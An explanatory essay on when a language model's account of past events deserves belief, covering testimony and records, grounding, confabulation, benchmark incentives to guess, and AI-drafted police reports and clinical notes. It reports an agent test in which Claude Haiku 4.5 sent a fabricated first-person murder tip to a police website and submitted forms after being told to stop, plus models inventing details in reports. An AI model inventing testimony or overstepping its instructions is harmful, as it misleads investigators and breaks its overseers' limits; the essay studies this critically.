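# Whether a language model's account of what happened can be believed

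## What makes an account of the past worth believing

A language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of text how writing tends to continue, and that writes by continuing it. People ask such programs what happened in a battle, what people decided at a meeting, what a piece of software did overnight, and why the program itself gave one answer and not another. The program produces an account, which is a text about what happened, what someone did, or why. The account is nearly always fluent, but that is separate from whether a reader has good reason to believe it. Historians, courts and philosophers have long asked the same question about human witnesses. Philosophers use the word warrant for whatever makes a belief reasonable to hold and not merely true by luck.

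A fluent account of the past can have no basis, as a message to the Philadelphia police shows. It was written by Claude Haiku 4.5, which Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) introduces as a small, fast model suited to coding and operating a computer. The message arrived at 11:27 p.m. on 18 July 2026 through PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, a website that collects tips about unsolved homicides. The model wrote that it might have information about a case and added, "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area around" a certain street in the same period. It then asked the police to get in touch. The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* quotes this wording from Anthropic. There was no witness, and the web page the model was using described no suspect, so "the description" referred to nothing.

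The model was working as an agent, meaning that software connected it to tools such as a web browser so that it could act as well as write. Its job that night was to make up example tasks on randomly selected web pages and then perform them. Its instructions forbade it to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, make purchases or submit anything destructive, but they did not rule out sending forms. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, has a category for cases in which a model submits a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. The harm was small because the message went to spam and no homicide investigator saw it.

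Everything in the tip came from either the model's weights, the numbers fixed in training that store what it has learned, or its context, the text it can read while it writes, including documents and the results of its tools. The weights supplied the style of a police tip and the context supplied the street, but neither contained a sighting. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, gives much the same explanation in PhillyVoice: the model needed sample text for the form, so it imitated the way people usually word their tips, regardless of whether the content was true. She also points out that if agents carry out a million tasks a day, a mistake that happens once in 10,000 tasks happens about a hundred times a day. The figures are only an illustration, but they make it hard to treat the Philadelphia tip as a freak event.

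### Testimony, records and traces

Most of what anyone knows about the past came from other people. A woman sees a man in the street, remembers him and tells a detective. If the detective believes her, he relies on a chain: she stood where she could see, her memory kept what she saw, she is telling him what she remembers, and he understands her words as she means them. This is testimony, a statement by someone who vouches for it, on which a hearer relies. The vouching is important because it gives the detective somebody to go back to. He can ask how far away she stood and how good the light was, and she will have to answer for it if the story turns out false. (Philosophers disagree about whether he needs independent grounds for trusting her in the first place.)

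The tip used the language of testimony, especially "I recall", without the chain that should lie behind it. A detective could not even contact the sender as a last resort. The message asked the police to make contact, but the model had left the optional name and contact fields blank.

A record is a trace that the event itself produces, or that somebody or something makes at the time, such as camera footage, a till receipt or a server's list of incoming forms. An agent's log, a list of its actions that the surrounding software writes rather than the model, is also a record. Relying on a record does not depend on a witness's sincerity, but the mechanism must have been working, the result must be unaltered, and the recording must come from the time in question. It must also have captured the relevant part of the event. A camera pointed at the front door does not show what happened at the back.

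The Philadelphia police searched the website's records and found the tip after Anthropic told them about it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026). The entry is excellent evidence that someone or something sent those words to the site, but it is no evidence that anyone was standing near the street, because that statement was baseless. A claim stored in an official system is easy to mistake for a record of the event it describes, even though its presence there shows only that it was submitted.

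A record is also useful only if someone reads it. The entry was in the system for 81 days before the department knew what it was. Records can also settle disagreements between honest people. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI*, which draws on the department's statement, gives 7 October as the date Anthropic notified the police, while Lior gives the 8th. Neither has any obvious reason to get it wrong, and the time stamp on Anthropic's first message to the department would settle it.

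Sometimes nobody saw an event and nothing recorded it, but it left a trace, such as skid marks, a forced lock or money missing from the accounts. An investigator then reasons from the trace to its most likely cause. Anyone who accepts the conclusion is trusting that the investigator knows what produces such traces and has considered the other explanations. The inference can be weak even when the trace itself is well established.

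Anthropic's account of the tip rests partly on a record and partly on inference. The company has the transcript of the test, the running text of what the model wrote and did, which records the submission. It has to infer why the model sent the form. On the company's reading, the model seemed to be creating example content and was not trying to deceive anyone, but Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* adds that the company expects its view may change with further analysis. That caution is justified, because a transcript can contain every word and click without establishing the model's purpose.

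### Accuracy and grounding

Two tests apply to any account of the past. An account is accurate if what it states is true, and grounded if it would have been different had the facts been different. The tests often give the same verdict, so people seldom separate them, but an account can pass either one and fail the other.

Suppose the manager of an office building wants to know when the last person left on Thursday. The caretaker goes home at five, but he writes "half past six" on the sheet because that is when the last person usually leaves. This Thursday he happens to be right. His note is accurate but ungrounded, because he would have written the same thing if somebody had stayed until nine. The electronic lock on the front door recorded half past seven, which is an hour off because nobody put its clock back in the autumn. But if somebody had stayed until nine, the lock would have recorded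 ten. A manager who finds out about the clock can subtract an hour to get the right time. The caretaker's note can't be corrected this way, because nothing that happened on Thursday evening went into it.

A score for accuracy can hide this completely. Suppose that people stay late on one Thursday in ten. The caretaker, who always writes the usual time, is right 90% of the time. Suppose also that the manager buys a cheap motion sensor, which tells late Thursdays from ordinary ones and is right 85% of the time on either kind. On accuracy the caretaker wins. Yet before reading his note the manager should think a late night 10% likely, and after reading it she should still think it 10% likely, because the note would look the same either way. When the sensor signals a late night, the probability becomes

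0.10 × 0.85 / (0.10 × 0.85 + 0.90 × 0.15) ≈ 0.39,

and when it signals an ordinary night the probability of a late one drops to about 2%. What matters is a ratio: how likely this account would be if it were true, divided by how likely it would be if it were false. For the sensor's signal of a late night the ratio is 0.85 to 0.15, or nearly 6. For the caretaker's note it is 1, and evidence with a ratio of 1 should not move anybody, however good the caretaker's record looks at the end of the year.

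An account can be grounded in something other than the event it describes, and this is a large complication with language models. The caretaker's note would tell a newcomer when people in the office usually leave, because it depends on what happens on most Thursdays and not on what happened on this one. We therefore have to ask what an account is grounded in, as well as whether it is grounded. If the police web page had named a different street, the tip would presumably have named that street instead. The street is the one detail that suggests local knowledge, but it depends on a web page that any visitor could read. The words would have been the same no matter who was there on the night of the killing.

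Part of the tip may be true, since somebody was surely near that street at some point in the period. But a claim that vague is accurate only because it is hard to get wrong, and a detective can't use it.

The tip was correctly marked as spam, but police officials have not explained why it was marked. If the reason was the blank contact fields, the system would also have marked a tip from a real witness who was too frightened to leave a name, and it was right about this message without detecting anything false in it.

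Grounding is usually a more useful test for a reader than truth, because anyone who could check directly whether the account is true would not need the account. The reader can often find out how the account was produced and whether the facts could have influenced it. A grounded account can still be false, as the lock example shows, but its errors have causes that a person can look for.

### Reconstruction, confabulation and lies

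Much respectable knowledge about the past is reconstruction, an account pieced together afterwards from partial evidence. Accident investigators and historians work this way, and most psychologists think that ordinary remembering involves some reconstruction. Anthropic's description of the July test, which the company assembled after coming across the submission on 28 September, is also a reconstruction. The quality of a reconstruction depends on the evidence used and the care taken over the gaps, and a careful one shows where evidence is missing.

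A confabulation is a plausible account that fills gaps in the evidence without a sufficient link to the facts and without any intent to deceive. Doctors first used the term for patients with damaged memories, but psychologists have since produced something like it in healthy people. A confabulation can look exactly like a sound reconstruction, because both are coherent and detailed and may be written in a confident first person. They differ in how they were produced, so reading the text more closely may not distinguish them.

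A lie is a statement that the speaker believes to be false and makes in order to deceive. A lie can therefore be better grounded than a confabulation, because the liar has to keep track of the truth in order to avoid it. A detective who works out what a suspect is avoiding has learned something, whereas someone who confabulates isn't hiding a truth that the detective could uncover.

On the evidence so far, the Philadelphia tip is better described as confabulation than as fraud. The police, whom Search Engine Journal quotes, objected that an AI system had presented "fabricated information" as coming from somebody who knew about a killing. The White House's Super Intelligence Force, a new unit that oversees AI development and safety, went further. Its statement, which Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites*, referred to "unauthorised and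 fraudulent use of government and other systems", though it was describing the company's incidents as a group and not the tip in particular. Fraud implies an intention to deceive. If Anthropic has read the transcript correctly, there was none, and the tip was more like the made-up name a bank prints on a sample cheque, but without a label marking it as a sample. Intent matters to blame and to how Anthropic should change its training, but it doesn't affect the tip's value as evidence, because a detective who had followed it up would have wasted the same amount of time either way.

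### What a model's account can be about

The tip concerned an event in the world, but a model can also give an account of its own actions, or of what caused its answers or actions. Each kind of account has to be checked against different evidence. Suppose somebody had asked Claude Haiku 4.5, later that night, what it had been doing. "A person was standing near that street" is a claim about the world, and a reader could check it only against evidence from the time and place of the killing. "I filled in a tip form and sent it" is about the model's own action, which a reader could check in the log. "I sent it because I took it for sample content" is about the cause of that action, which no log records.

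A stated reason is plausible if it sounds like something that would lead to the answer or action, and faithful if it matches what in fact led there. In another case from the same batch of incidents, testers told Claude Haiku 4.5 to stop before the final submission of a form, and it submitted the form anyway, several times. The explanation, in Search Engine Journal's summary, is that it expected another confirmation page. That is very plausible, since many websites have such a page and people make the same mistake. Whether it is faithful depends on what the model would have done on a form clearly marked as having no further page, which the explanation alone can't settle. If the model had stopped there, the expectation was probably the cause, but if it had submitted that form too, the cause was something else, even though the explanation would be equally plausible.

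## How a language model produces a statement about the past

Somebody asks a chat program in what year the Great Fire of London broke out. The software cuts the question into tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks. The model then calculates, for every token in its vocabulary, the probability that it comes next. The software draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text, until the model produces a token that marks the end of the answer. The probability of a whole answer, given the question, is the product of the single steps:

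p(w₁w₂…wₙ) = p(w₁) × p(w₂ | w₁) × … × p(wₙ | w₁…wₙ₋₁).

The training text repeatedly gives 1666 as the year of the London fire, so nearly all the probability goes to that year. If the question is instead about a fire at a village mill, which one local newspaper reported and nobody mentioned again, the model may have learned that stories of this kind mostly belong to the nineteenth century. It might give "18" a probability of 0.7 and then "74" a probability of 0.04, so that 1874 has a probability of 0.7 × 0.04 = 0.028. Once the model has begun the sentence, though, it has to supply some year, and it draws one. The reader sees "1874" in a sentence worded just like the one containing "1666". Only the probabilities showed that the second answer was less certain, and a chat program normally discards them.

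The year 1874 is now part of the model's input for the next step. If the answer goes on to the fire brigade, the model will favour equipment that suits the 1870s. A guess at one step becomes a premise for all the later ones, so a long account can be consistent and still rest on a random choice. Some software always picks the most probable token, which makes the answer repeatable but adds no evidence for the year.

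Whether a language model's statement can be trusted depends on which facts went into its token probabilities. Writing one token at a time isn't in itself a reason for distrust, since people also produce one word at a time, as *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) points out.

### Where facts can enter

Facts can reach the probabilities through the weights or through the context. The draw adds no facts because it only chooses among the candidates. Most answers, even very short ones, use both routes. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024, a sentence to finish about the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it wrote "Austin". The researchers found internal activity that stood for Texas, a word not in the prompt. When they replaced it with the activity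 for California, the model wrote "Sacramento". The context supplied Dallas, and the weights supplied the facts that Dallas is in Texas and that Austin is the capital of Texas.

*Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) describes models trained on anonymised text, which leaves them with little ability to recall facts from training. On LAMA, a test of factual recall, an ordinary model with 1.7 billion weights answered 34.7% of the questions correctly without any supporting text, and its counterpart trained on anonymised text answered 3.9%. The models trained on anonymised text could still answer questions that came with a passage to read, and on those questions their confidence matched their accuracy somewhat better than that of the ordinary models. To some extent, then, a model can learn to handle language without storing facts about particular people and places.

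The finished text doesn't mark which route produced a sentence. The model can write "according to the minutes" whether or not the context contains any minutes, because it generates that phrase the same way as everything else.

A model can get a fact wrong even when the fact is in its context. In May 2025 Kalai and his co-authors asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten trials it answered 2 or 3. Models receive such a word in pieces, for instance D/EEP/SEE/K, so the spelling isn't directly available to them. A related model that wrote the word out letter by letter first correctly answered 1.

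### Why polish and detail prove so little

A language model learns grammar from every sentence in its training text, and it learns how newspapers report fires from many of them. Perhaps only one sentence gives the date of a particular mill fire. The model therefore learns to write a convincing report of a fire long before it learns the facts that would go into one.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" reports what three chatbots answered when asked for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation. ChatGPT gave "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning" and the year 2002. DeepSeek gave a different title and placed the dissertation at Harvard in 2005, and Llama, Meta's model, gave a third title and placed it at MIT in 2007. All three titles sound like dissertations in his field, but every title and year is wrong. Kalai finished at Carnegie Mellon in 2001. When DeepSeek-V3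 was asked for his birthday and told to answer only if it knew, it gave three different dates in three attempts, none of them in the right season.

Detail in a human witness's account is some evidence that it is true, because inventing detail takes effort and risks contradiction. A model can add a university and a year with no extra effort. In terms of the ratio from the previous section, a polished and detailed answer is nearly as likely when the facts are missing as when they are there, so it should barely change the reader's confidence. Detail even makes a guess more likely to be false. For example, a guess that someone's birthday is "sometime in autumn" is much more likely to be right than a guess of "30 September".

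### The link to facts that appear only once

Kalai and his co-authors try to calculate how many false statements a model should make after pretraining, the stage in which it learns only to predict text. They assume ideal conditions, with no errors at all in the training text. Their argument starts from a simpler task, which is to look at a plausible statement and say whether it is valid. Any language model can do this task after a fashion: count a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above a certain threshold, and as an error otherwise. The test set is half valid statements and half random errors. If err_iiv is the share that the model sorts wrongly ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"), then the share of errors in what it writes satisfies

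err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ.

|V| is the number of valid statements and |E| the number of plausible errors. For one person's birthday there are 364 wrong dates and only two valid replies, the right date and "I don't know", so this term is tiny. The term δ measures miscalibration. A forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days for which she forecasts a 70% chance of rain. δ is a weaker check of the same kind: it compares how much probability the model places on the statements above the threshold with how much of the real text falls there. Pretraining tends to make δ small, because if the model put too much or too little on those statements, a simple rescaling would improve its predictions, and training looks for such improvements.

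If a birthday never appears in the training text, the model can only guess whether a given date is right, so err_iiv is close to a half and err is close to one. The paper uses a method that goes back to Alan Turing to estimate how often such gaps occur. If 200 of 1,000 statements about birthdays each concern a person who appears in none of the others, a statement drawn at random has a 20% chance of being about someone missing from the rest. That statement can stand in for the next one to arrive, so about 20% of further statements should concern people not yet mentioned. The share of facts that occur exactly once is therefore an estimate of how much is missing altogether.

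The model has to imitate text in which people do state birthdays, since someone who writes an obituary normally has the date. If it states dates as often as the text does, it will also state them for people whose dates it never saw, and it will be wrong 364 times in 365. For facts of this arbitrary kind, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the peer-reviewed version of the work, prove that with a probability of at least 99%

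err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

where sr is the share of once-seen facts among N training examples. With sr at 20%, a hundred million examples and perfect calibration, the floor is about 18%. With one million examples the guarantee falls to about 8%, although the rate one would expect is still near 20%.

The argument fits country capitals, which every large body of text repeats and models rarely get wrong. It also suggests that accounts of the past will be weakest on facts that appear only once in the training text. The paper mentions obituaries and the notes of town meetings, and much of local and family history is similar. References to books and articles fit the argument less well, because publications usually turn up in many places and yet models have often invented them. The paper's explanation is that a neural network may be a poor substitute for a catalogue, even when the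 titles were in its training text. That is reasonable, but it means that a model can get a fact wrong even when it is common in print.

*Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) reports that when Miao and Kearns varied the share of once-seen facts in simulations, false statements rose and fell as predicted. But *Innovation* (2026) shows that the theory's original bound, from 2023, is uninformative once the body of text is large enough, unless one makes a further assumption about how probabilities are distributed.

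No version proves that a finished product must invent things. A program that answers a fixed list of questions and replies "I don't know" to all others never invents anything, but it is badly calibrated as a predictor of text. Less drastic forms of deliberate miscalibration can also help. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) reports that Miao and Kearns cut false statements by up to 40% by giving some training examples extra weight.

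### What the marking rewards

After pretraining, companies train a model further to behave as an assistant, and they could use this stage to teach it to admit ignorance. Kalai and his co-authors argue that the usual tests discourage this. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Even a guess with a 10% chance of being right scores 0.1 points on average, which is more than "I don't know" scores, so a company that wants a high score has a reason to prefer a model that guesses.

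The remedy they propose is to take points off for errors and to tell the model how many. If an error costs t/(1 − t) points, an answer that is right with probability p is worth on average

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t),

which is above zero only when p is greater than t. For t = 0.5 the penalty is 1 point, for 0.75 it is 3, and for 0.9 it is 9. The guess with a 10% chance is now worth −0.8 points at the lowest of these penalties and −8 at the highest. An answer that is 80% likely to be right is worth giving when errors cost 3 points but not when they cost 9.

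Scoring models only on accuracy can hide large differences in how often they give wrong answers. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini got 20.6% right and its GPT-5-mini got 16.0%. But o4-mini got 76.8% wrong and GPT-5-mini only 20.8%, because GPT-5-mini declined to answer most of the questions. When researchers told both models that there was no penalty for errors, GPT-5-mini guessed too and came out slightly ahead, with 21.8% right to o4-mini's 20.2%. GPT-5-mini could recall about as much as o4-mini, and had scored lower at first because it guessed less.

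Of the ten influential tests examined in the paper, nine give no credit for "I don't know". That shows there is an incentive to guess, but not how much of the guessing in current models it causes. GPT-5-mini is evidence that a company can train against the incentive. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) asked models questions beyond what they had learned and sorted the replies that were not correct into wrong answers and refusals. Wrong answers made up 98–99% of these replies for GPT-4.1, 3–4% for the small GPT-5 models, and an average of 11% for Anthropic's Claude models. Differences this large seem to reflect decisions about training more than a property all language models share.

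### A familiar name can switch off "I don't know"

Lindsey and colleagues identified one way assistant training can produce restraint. They approximated Claude 3.5 Haiku with a second model built from "features", units of activity that people can often interpret, and traced how these features affect one another. They then tested their findings by turning features up or down in the original model.

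One test used the name Michael Batkin, which the model did not connect with anybody. Outside the chat format, the model completed "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "pickleball". In the chat format, it replied with an apology and wrote that it could find no record of him. The researchers found a group of "can't answer" features that seem to be active by default in any chat, and features for unfamiliar names increase their activity. A question about the basketball player Michael Jordan activates features for familiar people and known answers, which suppress the "can't answer" group, and the model replies "Basketball". When the researchers strengthened the known-answer features in the question about Batkin, the model named a sport more or less at random, sometimes chess.

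The same mechanism can misfire without any interference. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous paper on image recognition that he did not write. The features for familiar names were weakly active, and when the researchers suppressed them enough, the model declined to answer. When asked about Josh Batson, one of the researchers and a less familiar name, it declined straight away. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, calls the result of a misfire confabulation, in which the default refusal is off and the model produces a plausible answer because it has no real one available.

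The switch responds to whether a name is familiar, but the question may be about something much more specific. Karpathy's name appears often in the training text, but the model may still be unable to match him with a particular paper. If other models work in a similar way, their accounts of minor episodes in famous people's lives call for particular care, because a familiar name is enough for the model to answer, even if the episode appeared in print only once.

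This is a case study of one small model, and the method gave the researchers a satisfying picture for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They had to turn the features up or down very strongly to get these effects, and turning up the unfamiliar-name features did not make the model refuse the question about Jordan. They concluded that they had found only part of the mechanism.

### How often recall is right

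The same process also produces a great many correct answers, and not by luck. If the London fire had broken out in 1667, the books would say so, and the training text, the weights and the answer would all have been different. An answer from the weights can therefore be grounded in the event through a long chain of other people's writing, much as a schoolteacher's knowledge of the fire is. A mistake that many books repeat reaches the model in the same way. That a model "only predicts the next word" is thus a poor reason to dismiss everything it writes about the past. But readers can't tell from the form of the answers that 1666 has such a chain behind it and 1874 does not.

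The reader therefore has to judge a single answer by how often such answers are right. In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues put the SimpleQA questions to four leading models of the time. A typical question asks in which years the Mexican general Santa Anna was vice president. The shares below for wrong answers and for no answer were calculated by subtraction from the published scores.

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Right, among answers given |
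|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 1% | 72% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 7% | 53% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 4% | 51% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 33% | 55% |

Claude Opus 4.5 looks by far the weakest on accuracy, but when it did answer, its answers were slightly more reliable than those from GPT-5 or Grok 4.

Newer models do considerably better on a different test, *AA-Omniscience*, from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. It consists of difficult questions in fields such as law, health and software. A model's score is the percentage of questions it gets right minus the percentage it gets wrong, so scores can range from −100 to 100. When the test launched in November 2025, the best models scored only slightly above zero (Artificial Analysis, 2025). During 2026 GPT-5.5 reached 57% accuracy and a score of 20, so it got about 37% of the questions wrong. By October 2026 the firm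 had removed the questions that had become too easy. On the new version, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68%, and its score of 46 implies that it gets about 22% of the questions wrong.

Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest score, 54, though it gets fewer questions right than Claude Fable 5.1. When it fails to give a correct answer, it gives a wrong one only 11% of the time. These two figures imply that it gets about 59% of the questions right and 5% wrong, so when it does answer, it is right about 93% of the time, compared with about 76% for Fable. Carbon is therefore the better choice for someone who has to rely on an answer without checking it, while Fable suits someone who wants as many right answers as possible. The questions are deliberately hard, so these figures are not error rates for everyday use.

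After pretraining alone, a model's confidence can be quite a good guide to which of its answers are right, at least on multiple-choice questions. Kalai and colleagues reproduce a comparison from OpenAI in which the probabilities that GPT-4 gave to its answers matched how often they were right, but further training spoiled the match. Their experiment of February 2026 tested something closer to what a user can ask for. They told the four models in the table to answer only if they were more than 75% likely to be right, and in another round more than 90%, and explained the scoring. All four scored below zero in both rounds, so they would have done better not to answer. The scoring implies that fewer than 75% of the answers they gave in the first round were right, and fewer than 90% in the second.

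Asking a model to state its confidence as a number has not worked much better. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions that models answer with a stated confidence, most models had calibration errors above 70% when the same researchers reviewed it. They add that this measure can mislead, because a model that always states 0% confidence has no calibration error if it is always wrong and the largest possible error if it is always right.

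Larger models do not seem to get better automatically at declining to answer when they should. *DeclineCraft* (2026) gave models search results and measured how often they declined when they should have. Among the 20 models whose size is public, larger ones answered more questions correctly but were not significantly better at declining. Across all 27 models, newer ones were no better at declining than older ones.

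## Accounts written from a recording or document

If someone pastes the local newspaper's report of the mill fire into the chat and asks again for the year, the model no longer has to guess. It writes 1891 because the report does, so its answer is grounded in the report and, through it, in the fire. Police forces, hospitals and news readers now rely on software that puts a recording or an article into a model's context for the model to write up. The source determines much of the text, but the model still chooses what to include and in what order, and it can add facts and causes that aren't in the source.

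### Six sentences from one conversation

In a hypothetical case, a police officer goes to a car park where somebody has damaged a car. His body camera records a conversation with a woman who lives opposite. She tells him, "I heard a bang and looked out, and there was a white van pulling away from it." He asks whether she saw the van hit the car, and she answers, "Yeah, well, no, I heard it." When he asks about the number plate, she says, "It ended in 47, I think." Software transcribes the conversation, and a model uses the transcript to write a narrative for his report.

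| Sentence in the narrative | Status | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| The witness heard a bang and looked out. | Stated | Her own words |
| She saw a white van pulling away from the parked car. | Stated | Her own words |
| The van had struck the parked car. | Inferred | The bang and the departing van |
| The van's number plate ended in 47. | Stated, but with certainty added | She said "I think" |
| The driver left to avoid responsibility for the damage. | Added | Nobody mentioned a motive |
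| I inspected the car and found fresh damage to the rear bumper. | Added | Nobody mentioned an inspection or a bumper |

Changing the transcript shows where each sentence came from. If the woman had said 74, the narrative would give 74. The sentence about the driver's motive would stay the same after almost any change to her words, because it comes from the way such reports usually continue. The officer said nothing aloud about the bumper. The sentence about it may well be true, since an officer at the scene would probably look at the car, but if it is, it is true in the same way as the caretaker's "half past six".

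It is reasonable to infer that the van hit the car, and many officers would have done so. A defence lawyer would still challenge that inference first, because the van may have been leaving the next space when something else made the noise. The narrative makes this challenge harder by leaving out the woman's "no". It also puts the collision straight after what she saw, so a prosecutor will probably assume she saw the collision too. Checking each claim in the narrative against the transcript would catch the claims about the bumper and the motive, but it could miss the "no", because no sentence in the narrative corresponds to it.

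Police reports drafted with AI have contained serious errors. *AI is writing police reports, but studies find it doesn't save time* (Fradella and White, 2026) recounts a case that Australia's ABC News reported in October 2026. The draft included a claim that someone with a hidden firearm had previously threatened a woman's life, but according to the officer who reviewed the footage, she had said there were no threats. He caught the error because he was testing the tool on an old case. In Seattle, a prosecutor's memo from September 2024 described a draft that placed an officer at a crime scene he had not attended. Criminal Legal News reports that the prosecutor's office stopped accepting police narratives written with AI.

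### What the transcript gets wrong or leaves out

The model that writes the narrative often receives only a transcript made by a speech-recognition program. If the transcript contains mistakes, the narrative can match it perfectly and still be wrong about the conversation. *Towards AI-Driven Policing* (2025) tested one such program, Whisper, on body-camera footage. Whisper did well on routine traffic stops, but in chaotic scenes it repeated phrases and missed important details.

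Some of these mistakes are harmless because they are too absurd for a doctor to sign. *Transforming Cardiology with AI* describes one clinic's Dutch drafts, in which the drug pantoprazole became "plantenzorg" (plant care) and the drug nebivolol became a remark that the patient reported no fun. The clinic also once caught the line "Advice: continue chemotherapy" in a draft, after a patient had told the cardiologist about earlier cancer treatment. That mistake is much easier to overlook because it sounds like something a doctor would write.

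Audio alone also leaves things out. Draft One, the best-known tool for writing police reports, works from a body camera's audio, not its video. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, asks how such a tool handles a suspect who keeps saying "yeah" only to show that he is listening (EFF 2025). In text, that can look like agreement or even a confession. The deputy police chief of Anchorage, Alaska, whom EFF quotes elsewhere, objects that the software cannot report what an officer saw but did not mention.

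Video helps, but it also introduces errors. *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* gave a system both video and audio of simulated conversations about patients' medicines. The system made errors on 46 of 2,160 items of information, or about 2%. Ten were omissions and 36 were wrong entries, including a prawn allergy recorded as no known allergies.

### Police reports from body-camera audio

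Axon, which makes police body cameras, also sells Draft One, software that transcribes the cameras' audio and uses a language model to write a first version of the police report. The officer then edits, completes and signs it. Its main attraction is saving time, since officers can spend hours of a shift on reports. Police in Fort Collins, Colorado, found that a report took 8 minutes with Draft One and 23 without it, according to KQED. Axon advertised a time saving of 82% from the same department, but those figures give a saving of 65%.

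Ian Adams, a criminologist and former police officer, expected Draft One to save time but distrusted the 82% figure because it was based on officers' own estimates, he told Proof News (*Can AI Replace Cops' Work?*). He and colleagues, including a police lieutenant in Manchester, New Hampshire, ran a trial that randomly assigned officers to write reports with or without the tool. They registered their plan in advance so that they could not pick a favourable measure afterwards. *No Man's Hand* (Adams, Barter and colleagues, 2024) found that officers with the tool wrote their reports no faster than the others.

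The draft appears quickly, but officers have to verify and correct it. This checking is the main safeguard, and it uses up some of the time the draft saves. If a department reports a large time saving, its officers may be good at editing or may have stopped checking.

In a later experiment, Adams et al. tested report quality by giving 80 reports from a randomised trial to 92 police supervisors, who had approved reports for nearly 22 years on average and did not know which ones involved AI. Across 354 ratings, the supervisors found no difference in overall quality but rated the AI-assisted reports lower on accuracy. They were no better than chance at identifying those reports. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) quotes Adams's estimate that the difference in accuracy ratings would move a typical report from the 50th to the 36th percentile for perceived accuracy.

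This evidence is weaker than it may sound. Only 20 of the 80 reports came from Draft One. If the tool made no difference to accuracy, a gap at least this large would still turn up in about 4% of such experiments, and the researchers compared six qualities, which made a gap on at least one of them more likely to arise by chance. The AI-assisted reports scored lower on all six. The paper puts the probability of such agreement at 0.031, which is the probability that six coins all land the same way, 2 × (1/2)⁶. That calculation assumes the six ratings are independent, but they aren't, because a supervisor who finds a report inaccurate will probably also find it less useful. The supervisors also rated how accurate a report seemed, rather than counting its errors against the footage.

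Favourable results come mostly from the people who make the tools. *Auto-Drafting Police Reports from Noisy ASR Outputs* (2025) describes a drafting system and its developers' evaluation of it. Officers said it saved them almost 22 minutes per report, or 42% of their usual time. In a blind comparison of 113 pairs of reports, experts rated the assisted ones higher for terminology (4.20 against 3.97). The assisted reports also scored higher on the other measures, but only one of those differences was statistically significant. Better terminology is weak evidence that the events happened. Adams says that no independent evaluation supports vendors' claims to police departments.

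Critics should, however, compare the drafts with the reports officers write unaided, which also have faults. In the supervisors' experiment, experienced readers approved about 22% of reports, with or without AI. A tired officer writing from memory at the end of a shift can also drop the woman's "I think" or forget the 47. A draft made from the recording keeps a link to her actual words, which he may no longer remember. Checking both kinds of report against the same footage would show which method produces more errors.

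### Clinical notes from consultations

Many doctors now reduce their paperwork with an AI scribe, which listens to the consultation and drafts the note. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* summarises a study by Asgari and colleagues in which clinicians checked 12,999 sentences across 18 experimental set-ups. They found that 1.47% of the sentences contained something with no basis in the source, and they judged 44% of these inventions serious enough to affect a patient's diagnosis or treatment. The omission rate was 3.45%.

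A rate of 1.47% sounds small, but it applies to sentences, and a doctor signs whole notes. If a note has 30 sentences and errors fall independently, the probability of at least one invention is

1 − (1 − 0.0147)³⁰ ≈ 0.36,

and the probability of at least one serious invention is about 0.18. Real errors probably cluster in difficult consultations, which would leave more notes clean and some with several errors. Even so, a low error rate per sentence is compatible with a doctor meeting an invention every few notes.

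That fits what clinicians report. *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* describes an outpatient trial in which 47% of the staff who answered a survey had seen invented content, such as drug allergies, blood-pressure readings and living arrangements that nobody had discussed. That figure includes anyone who saw even one invention in weeks of use, so it doesn't measure the share of notes that contained inventions. Only a fifth of those who had seen inventions found them frequent. Some complaints were about how the tool selected material. One doctor noticed that it emphasised the minor problems when a consultation had covered several. Another wrote that it "jumped to conclusions that were not my own".

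Omission seems to be the most common fault. *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes* compared six products for family doctors and found omitted words or content in all six, but no errors in names or numbers. What counts as an omission is partly a matter of definition, because a note is supposed to be shorter than the conversation. The review *For the record* points out that transcription only has to match what people said, while writing a clinical record requires judgement about what can safely be left out. A missing detail is an error only if a competent doctor would have kept it, and doctors will not always agree on that.

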